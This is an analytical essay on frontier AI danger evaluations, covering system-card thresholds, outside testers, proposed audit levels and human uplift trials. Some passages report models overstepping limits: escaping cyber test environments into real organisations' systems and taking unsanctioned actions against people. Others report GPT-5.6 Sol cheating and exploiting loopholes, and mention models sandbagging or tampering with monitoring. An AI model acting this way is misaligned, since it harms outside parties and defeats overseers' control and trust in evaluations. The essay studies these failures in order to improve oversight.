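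Several criteria closely match the argument behind a below-threshold verdict. To get full marks for its cut-offs, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score under 60% (the level of a science undergraduate) would count strongly against the ability, while a score of 60% or more would count weakly in favour and lead to further testing. This unequal treatment is right for an easy test, because failing it is stronger evidence than passing it.

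The standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could earn full marks by honestly describing a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

Reed and colleagues then applied the standard to the cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. McCaslin and Righetti worked on both papers, so this was not an independent trial of the standard. The reviewers did, however, send their grades to the companies for comment before finalizing them. For o3, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on its best-documented test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result for Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria the reviewers tallied, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one company, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying each other's practices.

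No company met the other seven criteria. None published an example question, described its elicitation in full, or stated what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion. Even a reader who accepts every number in the card cannot test the company's conclusion without knowing what evidence would have changed it.

Reed and colleagues also found a case where the answer format concealed progress. On the virology test, OpenAI had o3 choose a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. When SecureBio ran the two models in its preferred format, which requires picking every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation of this format only after o3's release, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But someone who read the card would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

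### Replies to the critics

Developers can reply that some details of weapons tests must stay secret. McCaslin and colleagues allow a company to withhold sensitive details if it shows them to an independent party that vouches for them in the card. Reed and colleagues add that a company can black out the name of a pathogen and still print an example question. Secrecy explains only some of the gaps. Knowing a rubric's highest possible score or how many attempts a model had would not help an attacker, yet Ho and Berg found harmless details of this kind missing as well.

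Another defence is that judgement should not follow a formula. A company weighs many imperfect tests together, and a rigid rule could force a decision that the wider evidence does not support. Reed and colleagues grant that companies may have good reasons to work this way. They propose that a developer publish in advance which pattern of results would suggest a higher danger level, without binding itself to act on it. This seems a modest request, and OpenAI already had indicative thresholds for internal use.

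Precaution is a better answer where developers exercised it. A company that chooses the higher rating whenever in doubt does not need to prove that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, and Ho and Berg considered the decision "largely justified" even though they thought the evidence of real danger was weak. But the criticism of o3 and Sonnet 4 is that their developers chose the lower rating while in doubt, so precaution does not justify those ratings.

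Later in 2025 Stein-Perlman observed that a developer can show that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe in spite of them. Within about three months of his first critique, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all switched to the second argument, saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities and relying on safeguards. This answered much of the original complaint, because a company that already treats its model as dangerous no longer needs a test to show that the model can't help a novice.

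The developer does need to show that its filters stop misuse and that criminals cannot steal the model. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable plans and decent evidence for their filters, though not a full case for safety. Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about how its filters worked, and he doubted xAI's claims. On theft, he thought Google DeepMind had probably met the security standard it claimed, but that the standard was too low. He considered xAI's claim to be secure against criminal groups very implausible.

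Even after the change, companies still have to argue that their models fall below the next threshold up. A company that accepts that a model is High has to explain why it is not Critical, and Anthropic has to explain why a model does not reach CB-2. The harm at those levels would be greater, and the tests are newer.

### GPT-6 Astra's card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes much of what the critics wanted. It gives a cut-off for every biology test and explains where it came from. For the High level, three of the four cut-offs are the score of an expert at roughly the 80th percentile, and the fourth is the experts' most common answer to each question. For the Critical level, OpenAI drew on internal discussion and outside advice, including a survey of 14 external experts for three of the four tests. The Critical scores in the table are Astra's best reported scores, including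 those from a version that does not refuse, where OpenAI reported them.

| Level | Task | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Solve practical virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| High | Correct errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| High | Answer questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
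| High | Correct errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Critical | Predict which variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not applicable |
| Critical | Predict how mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | Not applicable |
| Critical | Predict which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | Not applicable |
| Critical | Predict how a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | Not applicable |

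Astra passed three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. One of those passes, on the tacit-knowledge test, depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra fell well short of the cut-off until OpenAI counted its refusals and incomplete answers as correct. Leaving those questions out is less generous, but Astra still passes, with a score of roughly 86%.

The results are similar to those of o3, which also reached expert level on three of four tests, but OpenAI gave o3 the lower rating. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI has since replaced one of the tests. Still, OpenAI's willingness to give a higher rating without proof probably explains much of the difference in ratings.

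OpenAI's conclusion that Astra falls below the Critical threshold is much easier to follow than its conclusion about o3. All four scores missed their cut-offs, most by a wide margin. OpenAI also explained that failure should count as evidence because predicting the effect of single mutations is a narrower task than designing something new, so a model that cannot do the first probably cannot do the second. It gave Astra data and software tools, and also ran three of the four tests on a version that does not refuse.

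The tests' coverage is now the weakest point. OpenAI says that coming up with creative ideas is another obstacle to making a novel weapon, but all four tests measure prediction. The other way for a model to qualify as Critical is to run a full engineering cycle without human help, and none of the tests requires this. OpenAI's verdict also covers chemical weapons, for which it uses the biology results as a proxy. OpenAI describes the cut-offs as preliminary and does not say what it would have concluded if Astra had passed one or two tests.

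Two older tests that OpenAI is retiring show how easily such measurements go wrong, though readers can assess the faults only because OpenAI described them. In one, a model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target, without being told that each set of five contained exactly one that did. Some versions of the model worked this out because a label in the test software included the words "single_true". Astra scored zero on this test, although the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, and OpenAI does not explain why. In the other, a computer program graded the model's DNA designs, and OpenAI worried that a model could get better at matching the program's mistakes without getting better at biology.

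OpenAI's reasoning about cyber risk improved more. To rule out the Critical level for Sol, OpenAI had the model look for and exploit flaws in widely used, well-defended software, and Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity in a standard configuration. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), his review of Sol's card, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that result and took it as strong evidence that Sol fell short of Critical. He was much less sure about Anthropic's Mythos. He thought it would count as Critical under OpenAI's definition, but conceded that from outside the proper answer was "maybe".

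OpenAI set Astra a similar task. Its experts supervised for safety but gave the model no ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI rated it Critical. Much the same kind of test had led to a negative verdict for the previous model, so a reader can see what evidence changes OpenAI's conclusion.

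Even here, the conclusion requires some judgement. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two successes. Irregular, which also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A strict reader could argue that Astra was still below the threshold. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution, and the downside is tighter restrictions for users.

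OpenAI now scores the virology test in the format SecureBio prefers, which is the one visible sign of outside influence on how it measures biology. That format had shown progress that was missing from o3's system card. OpenAI also publishes expert percentiles, which matches the reporting standard, but it does not credit the standard and may have had its own reasons.

### Anthropic's reasoning by comparison

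Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that Anthropic had been right to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 protections, but that its process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it treated the model as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, and therefore applied the same protections as for Opus 4.8.

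Anthropic's reasoning for Opus 5 was better than its reasoning for Sonnet 4. In 2025 it compared Sonnet 4 with a model that might already have crossed the threshold, which proved nothing. In 2026 it compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, which it had placed below CB-2. If that placement was right, a model no more capable than Mythos 5 must also be below CB-2. Coverage, elicitation and the cut-off therefore all depend on how well Anthropic had judged Mythos 5. Anthropic itself had called the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A small mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to every later model that Anthropic clears by comparison with it.

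Anthropic has made its wording of the CB-2 threshold clearer. In September 2026 it described CB-2 as the point where a model functionally replaces rare expert talent, and judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of it. Anthropic had already been interpreting the vaguer phrase "significant help" in much the same way. Outsiders can now see what they would have to show to disagree, although the threshold is still a description rather than a score.

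Anthropic noted that it had not specifically trained Opus 5 for cyber tasks and that any skill at cyberattack probably came from general improvement. That may explain the source of the skill, but it does not limit how strong the skill could be.

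## The view that outside checks are too brief and too dependent

A tester with access to the model could fill many of the gaps in a system card. Some critics welcome such testing but object to its terms. The developer chooses the tester, supplies the checkpoint, sets the dates and often has a say in what the tester may publish. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law requires listed companies to have an audit, and a regulator can punish auditors who do poor work. AI developers mostly choose whether to allow outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry association, says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate".

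*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing as it stood in December 2025. Testers rarely had more than a few weeks with a model and often had only days. They worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts that covered the scope of the test and the right to publish. Because a tester needs the developer's goodwill to see its next model, Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may avoid or soften findings that could cost them access. Their warning is not evidence that any tester has done so. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of testing. They know the conditions at first hand, but their organisations could gain work if companies had to commission deeper audits.

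### Eight days with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had about a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026, to assess two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the whole period, but the models kept the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests.

In those eight days, SecureBio ran four sets of biology questions on the later checkpoint, two sets of tasks that required the model to use software tools, and a test of which requests the model would refuse. Three biologists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in total talking to the models. In 2024, UK AISI described its ideal scheme as one in which a large jump in ability leads to several more weeks of work by subject experts, which could not be done in eight days.

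The refusals hardly affected the question sets. The later checkpoint refused no questions in two of them, 0.1% in the third and 4.9% in the fourth. Refusals had a much larger effect on the tool-use tasks, which resemble real laboratory planning more closely than an exam does. On most of the protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few remaining attempts.

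The test also could not show how well the finished product would resist misuse, because the content filters were off. SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model, and said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user. Even with the filters off, the version OpenAI supplied was too guarded for a full measurement of the model's ability. OpenAI later let SecureBio use the "railfree" variant of GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio depended on OpenAI to grant that better access.

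A short testing period makes a low score even harder to interpret, because the tester may not have had time to find the right prompts or tools. Brief outside tests are therefore more useful for flagging a concern than for supporting a conclusion that a model is below a threshold, although developers may cite them for either purpose.

Testers also lose some of the time they are given. According to Brundage and colleagues, they face tight limits on how many requests they can send and software faults that appear only after hours of testing. Developers sometimes update the model during the test, which can invalidate earlier results. Testers also have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developer.

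### What an audit would add

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside review based on deep and secure access to a company's unpublished information. Auditors verify the company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. An invited tester usually measures what a model can do, while an auditor would also find out whether the company ran its own tests as it described, who approved the release and whether the company was using other, riskier models internally.

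The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, and at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive.

| Level | Duration and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
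| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view of the model's inner workings, internal safety documents and interviews with staff | The auditor reproduced the company's own ability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | The auditor can see all major training runs, and the company has made no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
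| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware itself | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 "the peak of current practices in AI". They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level, but said that auditing in the full sense they meant did not yet exist. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1.

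AAL-1 would do little to settle a disputed below-threshold verdict, because an auditor at that level can miss abilities that take skill to draw out. AAL-2 would help more, because an auditor could rerun a sample of the company's tests, look for results the company had left out and investigate whether the model was underperforming on purpose. Someone outside the company would then know whether the evidence supported the danger rating, even if the details had to stay secret.

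The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 it estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with the methods available then. It estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, but stressed that these figures were very uncertain. Either sum is small for a leading AI company, so the harder obstacles are probably secrecy and the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on this kind of safety evaluation.

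New testers may not relieve the shortage where it is worst. Government institutes expect outside testers to often be short of resources, according to *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for such testers. The guide covers existing automatically graded tests but leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of human uplift and most of the special problems of testing AI agents. The evidence about danger is thinnest in these areas, which also need more expertise than a question set does.

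Even with longer access to a single model, an auditor could still make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, drawing a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. A company may have a well-controlled public product and a riskier model that only its staff use. It may also change a filter or add a tool after the test, so that the tested system no longer matches the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend continuous monitoring and audit findings that expire when the system changes materially.

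An audit also needs something specific to check, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that companies often make only vague claims about how well their safeguards work.

### The rules testers set for themselves

Eight evaluation groups, including SecureBio, METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard sets baseline terms for outside assessments. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes it as a checklist for showing that an assessment had enough independence, access and transparency to be meaningful. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published its own rules for meeting it, along with some rules that are stricter than the standard.

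SecureBio asks for a model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and for a version without safety filters or safety training. It discloses what access it received and for how long, and it says in its public report if that access was too limited to judge something important. These disclosures stop a developer from passing off a restricted test as a thorough one, but they do not oblige the developer to provide more access, and SecureBio sets no minimum number of days.

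SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it gives no developer financial or organisational control over its work. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor paid a fixed fee may still believe that future work depends on pleasing the client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to independence. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor might struggle to keep each client below such a limit.

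Someone other than the developer being tested could pay for the testing. Brundage and colleagues discuss funding from insurers, regulators or a levy on the industry, but they recommend no scheme because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the initial money. A pool would make testers less financially dependent on any one company, but even unpaid testers would still depend on developers for access.

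SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. When it considers publication appropriate, it releases its own report or statement alongside the company's, so readers need not rely on what the developer chooses to quote in its system card. But SecureBio does not promise a report on every assessment. When there is none, readers cannot tell whether the results were too sensitive to publish, not interesting enough to write up, or unwelcome to the developer.

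Developers see a SecureBio report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help an attacker, and it states whether any cuts affect its conclusions. A developer could still argue that an embarrassing detail is a trade secret, and SecureBio's rules do not specify who would settle the dispute. Published contracts would help outsiders judge how much room a company has to make such arguments. OpenAI has released excerpts from its testing agreements, but most terms across the industry remain private.

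SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private to stop developers from training models on the test. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, it may have learned the shared tasks rather than the subject. SecureBio also plants canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help it trace leaks. It gives developers summary scores instead of marks for each question, and forbids them to train on its material. These measures protect strongly against an inflated score, but they do less to prevent a score that is too low because the tester had only a week or the model refused to answer.

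SecureBio enforces all of this itself. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation, like the one the United States created for accountants after the Enron scandal. Without such a body, a less careful evaluator could claim to follow AEF-1, and a developer that disliked SecureBio's terms could look for someone easier to work with.

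### When tests reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, two of the main outside testers failed to contain models they were testing without the usual cyber safeguards. The first failures came to light after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations.

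In six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest incidents occurred in April, and neither company noticed the fault until July. In the most serious case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data.

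Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website from the same environment, according to OpenAI (2026). Irregular paused those evaluations and began work on a white paper about running them safely. One tester's mistake had disrupted checks on two rival developers, and that can easily happen again while companies rely on a small number of specialists.

UK AISI's incident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could fetch their own tools and work more like real attackers. UK AISI reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Two came from GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from another company's models. Anthropic later acknowledged that Mythos 5 had been involved. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three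 days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute described the attempts as unsuccessful and recorded no known real-world harm in its technical report, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

These failures weaken the assumption that an outside tester is more careful than the company it checks. They also interrupted outside testing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the external pause as covering models not yet released. Anthropic paused its internal tests only briefly, but the external ones stopped for "several weeks", according to Reuters. Both had resumed by 31 August.

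The halt did not cover every outside test of a Claude model. On 25 July, two days after Anthropic's decision, UK AISI began the evaluation that went wrong, which included Mythos 5. Anthropic had already given selected partners access to that model, which may explain the exception. But outsiders had to wait to test unreleased models, while Anthropic resumed testing its own models.

Anthropic had a good reason to stop the evaluations. It admitted that its security programme had overlooked them, "third-party evaluations above all", so letting them continue unchanged would have been reckless. But the decision also showed that outside testing depends completely on the developer. No tester could have insisted on finishing a test, and a company with a worse reason could have stopped one just as easily.

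Anthropic then set conditions for outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asked them to seal the test environment from the internet by default, check it before every evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may attack and monitor each run as it happens. Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that exceeds its permitted limits. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

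Most of these precautions are sensible, but they give developers more influence over the design of a test, while AEF-1 is meant to leave the choice of methods to the tester. They will also take time. Anthropic would like testers to probe the environment for weaknesses at length before an evaluation begins, which could use up much of a one-week window unless the developer extends it or the tester does this work in advance.

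### What dependent testers have still reported

Defenders of the present arrangements can answer that readers can allow for a tester's dependence on the developer if the tester discloses it. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, for example, lists the dates of access, the filters that OpenAI had switched off and the results that refusals had spoiled, so readers can give the question sets more weight than the protein-design tasks. Few readers could make that adjustment if a system card said only that outside experts had tested the model.

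The week also produced findings unfavourable to OpenAI. SecureBio reported that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals, and that some refusals still contained part of the answer. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work remained a critical biosecurity concern. This is good evidence that a tester who depends on a developer for access can still publicly criticise the developer's product.

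According to *Five Things*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules and exploited loopholes more than any model it had previously evaluated. METR also tried to estimate the length of tasks that Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It got 11.3 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published the finding and the estimates, and said that none of the estimates was a robust measurement.

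Even the failed cyber tests revealed something developers had missed. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular argued that the incidents showed the need for rigorous testing. Irregular had an interest in saying so, because it had left its own test environment open to the internet, but the argument has some force. Anthropic conceded that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it added new tests for the same behaviour.

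These cases rule out the strongest version of the complaint, that dependent testers only tell developers what they want to hear. They are weaker evidence about how often testers hold back, because outsiders can seldom tell when a finding has been softened or a report abandoned. Disclosure also cannot make up for tests that nobody had time to run. SecureBio disclosed that it had not systematically tested GPT-5.5's resistance to jailbreaks, but its readers still did not know how well the model would resist them.

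## The view that test scores overstate real uplift

Sceptics argue that developers and outside testers both measure the wrong thing, because they record what a model does in an exam or a simulation, not what a person achieves with it. This would still be true if a tester had months of access and every safeguard were switched off. If an independent laboratory repeats a developer's virology exam and gets the same score, it has confirmed the score without showing that anyone has become more dangerous.

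Few people in the field reject this view outright. The disagreement is about how much test scores differ from results in the lab. Anthropic has written that judging biological risk takes more than a quiz, and that trials should compare people using a model with people using the internet. Bryce Cai, who works on biology tests at SecureBio, calls the Virology Capabilities Test "pretty limited" because it covers only single exchanges (Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*). But the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants.

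### A trial at the laboratory bench

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial it reports between June and August 2025. The trial gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. None had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the procedures or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

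The tasks modelled viral reverse genetics (making a virus from a known genetic sequence). Participants worked with a virus used in gene therapy. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without (6.6%). Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

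Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. Someone learning to judge by eye whether cells are healthy may learn more from watching someone do it than from reading a description.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the model group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

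### What nine completions can exclude

There were only nine completions across both groups, so luck could easily have decided which group did better. Two more completions in the model group would have reversed the order. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the internet group's 6.6% completion rate to about a quarter of that level, or raising it to about 17%.

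Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the effect it was designed to find. They later calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

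The result is still evidence against a very large effect. If models had made completion five times as likely as in the internet group, about 25 people in the model group should have finished, but four did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly reports "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model that accounted for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to the AI models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. Pooling uses more of the evidence, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the result depends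 on the statistical model's assumptions. The best guess is a modest benefit, but there may have been none.

OpenAI's definition of High gives no number, so a reader could place an uplift of 1.4 times on either side of it. Laboratory uplift also does not translate directly into risk. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately, so even the nine who finished had not shown that they could carry out a whole project alone.

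### Anthropic's trial with written plans

Anthropic's own trial of Claude Opus 4, which Ho and Berg criticised for its odd cut-offs, gave a much larger figure. Groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift from the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70 times.

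Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, but judged Opus 4 too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections. It acknowledged that a written exercise is a weak proxy for a real attack because it leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Every participant also made critical errors, so the higher scores did not mean that anyone had produced a workable plan.

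Opus 4 was also among the models available in the bench trial, so a difference in models cannot explain much of the gap. The scoring can, because a plan earns marks for each correct part, while a laboratory workflow fails if any step fails. If a model improves nine steps out of ten but cannot teach the manual skill that the tenth requires, the average plan will score much higher, but hardly any novices will complete the workflow.

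In the planning exercise, participants can also hand in a plan without understanding it, because a model can write much of it for them, whereas at the bench they have to carry out the advice and notice when it is wrong. The length of the trials may matter too, since a model saves a lot of searching over two days, but a persistent person with a search engine can catch up over eight weeks. The two trials agree better on similar measures, as the model group was also ahead on partial progress in the bench trial.

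Computer-based tasks give results closer to Anthropic's. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models beat novices with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review by thinkingaides, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, above the expert baseline of 22%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. They were newer than the models the novices used, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can score much higher alone than a beginner does using it.

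### Agents that can choose a tool

If an AI agent could do the computational part of the work itself, a novice's poor questions would matter less. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Many scored at or near 80% when asked which specialised program performs a given function. Many scores fell to between 30% and 70% when the question described a particular design project instead.

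The agents then had to run two programs, one that predicts how mutations help a virus escape immunity and one that designs proteins. They usually took a sensible approach, but most could not complete the task reliably across repeated attempts. A single data-handling mistake often spoiled an attempt. Giving the agents more biological detail did not consistently help, and on one protein it seemed to make them perform worse.

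Lee and colleagues tested the agents on one program at a time, so the newsletter *Five Things* went beyond the evidence in reporting that they "repeatedly fell apart" when they had to string choices together into a realistic workflow. Lee and colleagues also cautioned that the project questions may have been harder. Refusals left little data on some of the strongest models, and a person watching the agent could probably have corrected many of its mistakes. The study shows that these agents were unreliable when working alone, but without a human comparison group it could not measure how much uplift they would give someone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) took evaluations of this kind as support for the opposite worry, that agents may reduce the expertise people need.

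A test of experimental judgement gives sceptics better support. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to the older LAB-Bench) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked agents what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The grading treats the laboratory's actual decision as correct, though another might sometimes have been as good. Agents often showed the relevant knowledge after a one-sentence hint, so a user who knew what to ask might get much more from them than these scores suggest.

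Developers have begun to build tests that look more like laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a set of 100 tasks using raw experimental data, because tests built on charts chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results (OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*). These tasks should make test scores a better guide to performance in the lab, but they still test the agent without a person using it.

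### Gary Marcus on Claude Mythos Preview

Cyberattacks don't require manual skill, since a model can do all the work on a computer. Sceptics of cyber uplift claims argue that test conditions are too easy and that developers exaggerate what is new. They mainly criticised Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) recounts that Anthropic restricted the model to roughly 50 organisations and reported thousands of vulnerabilities and 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser.

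The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied a day later in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that the test was much easier than a real attack because the target had "sandboxing" turned off. Sandboxing confines a compromised program so it cannot reach the rest of the computer. He also argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified set-up. Finally, he thought Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

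The sandboxing objection was a good one for the evidence of April 2026, because an exploit that works only without a standard defence is just a proof of concept. Outside testers' cyber ranges have a similar weakness when they lack active defenders. But GPT-6 Astra's later attack worked on the browser's official release, so nobody can now assume that such defences will stop the strongest models.

Marcus's point about open-weight models is harder to assess, because a simplified set-up can remove the hardest part of the job, which is often knowing where to look. If he is right, Mythos adds less to what attackers could already do because dangerous tools are already available. That would be a reason not to single out Mythos, but it gives little reason to worry less about AI-assisted attacks.

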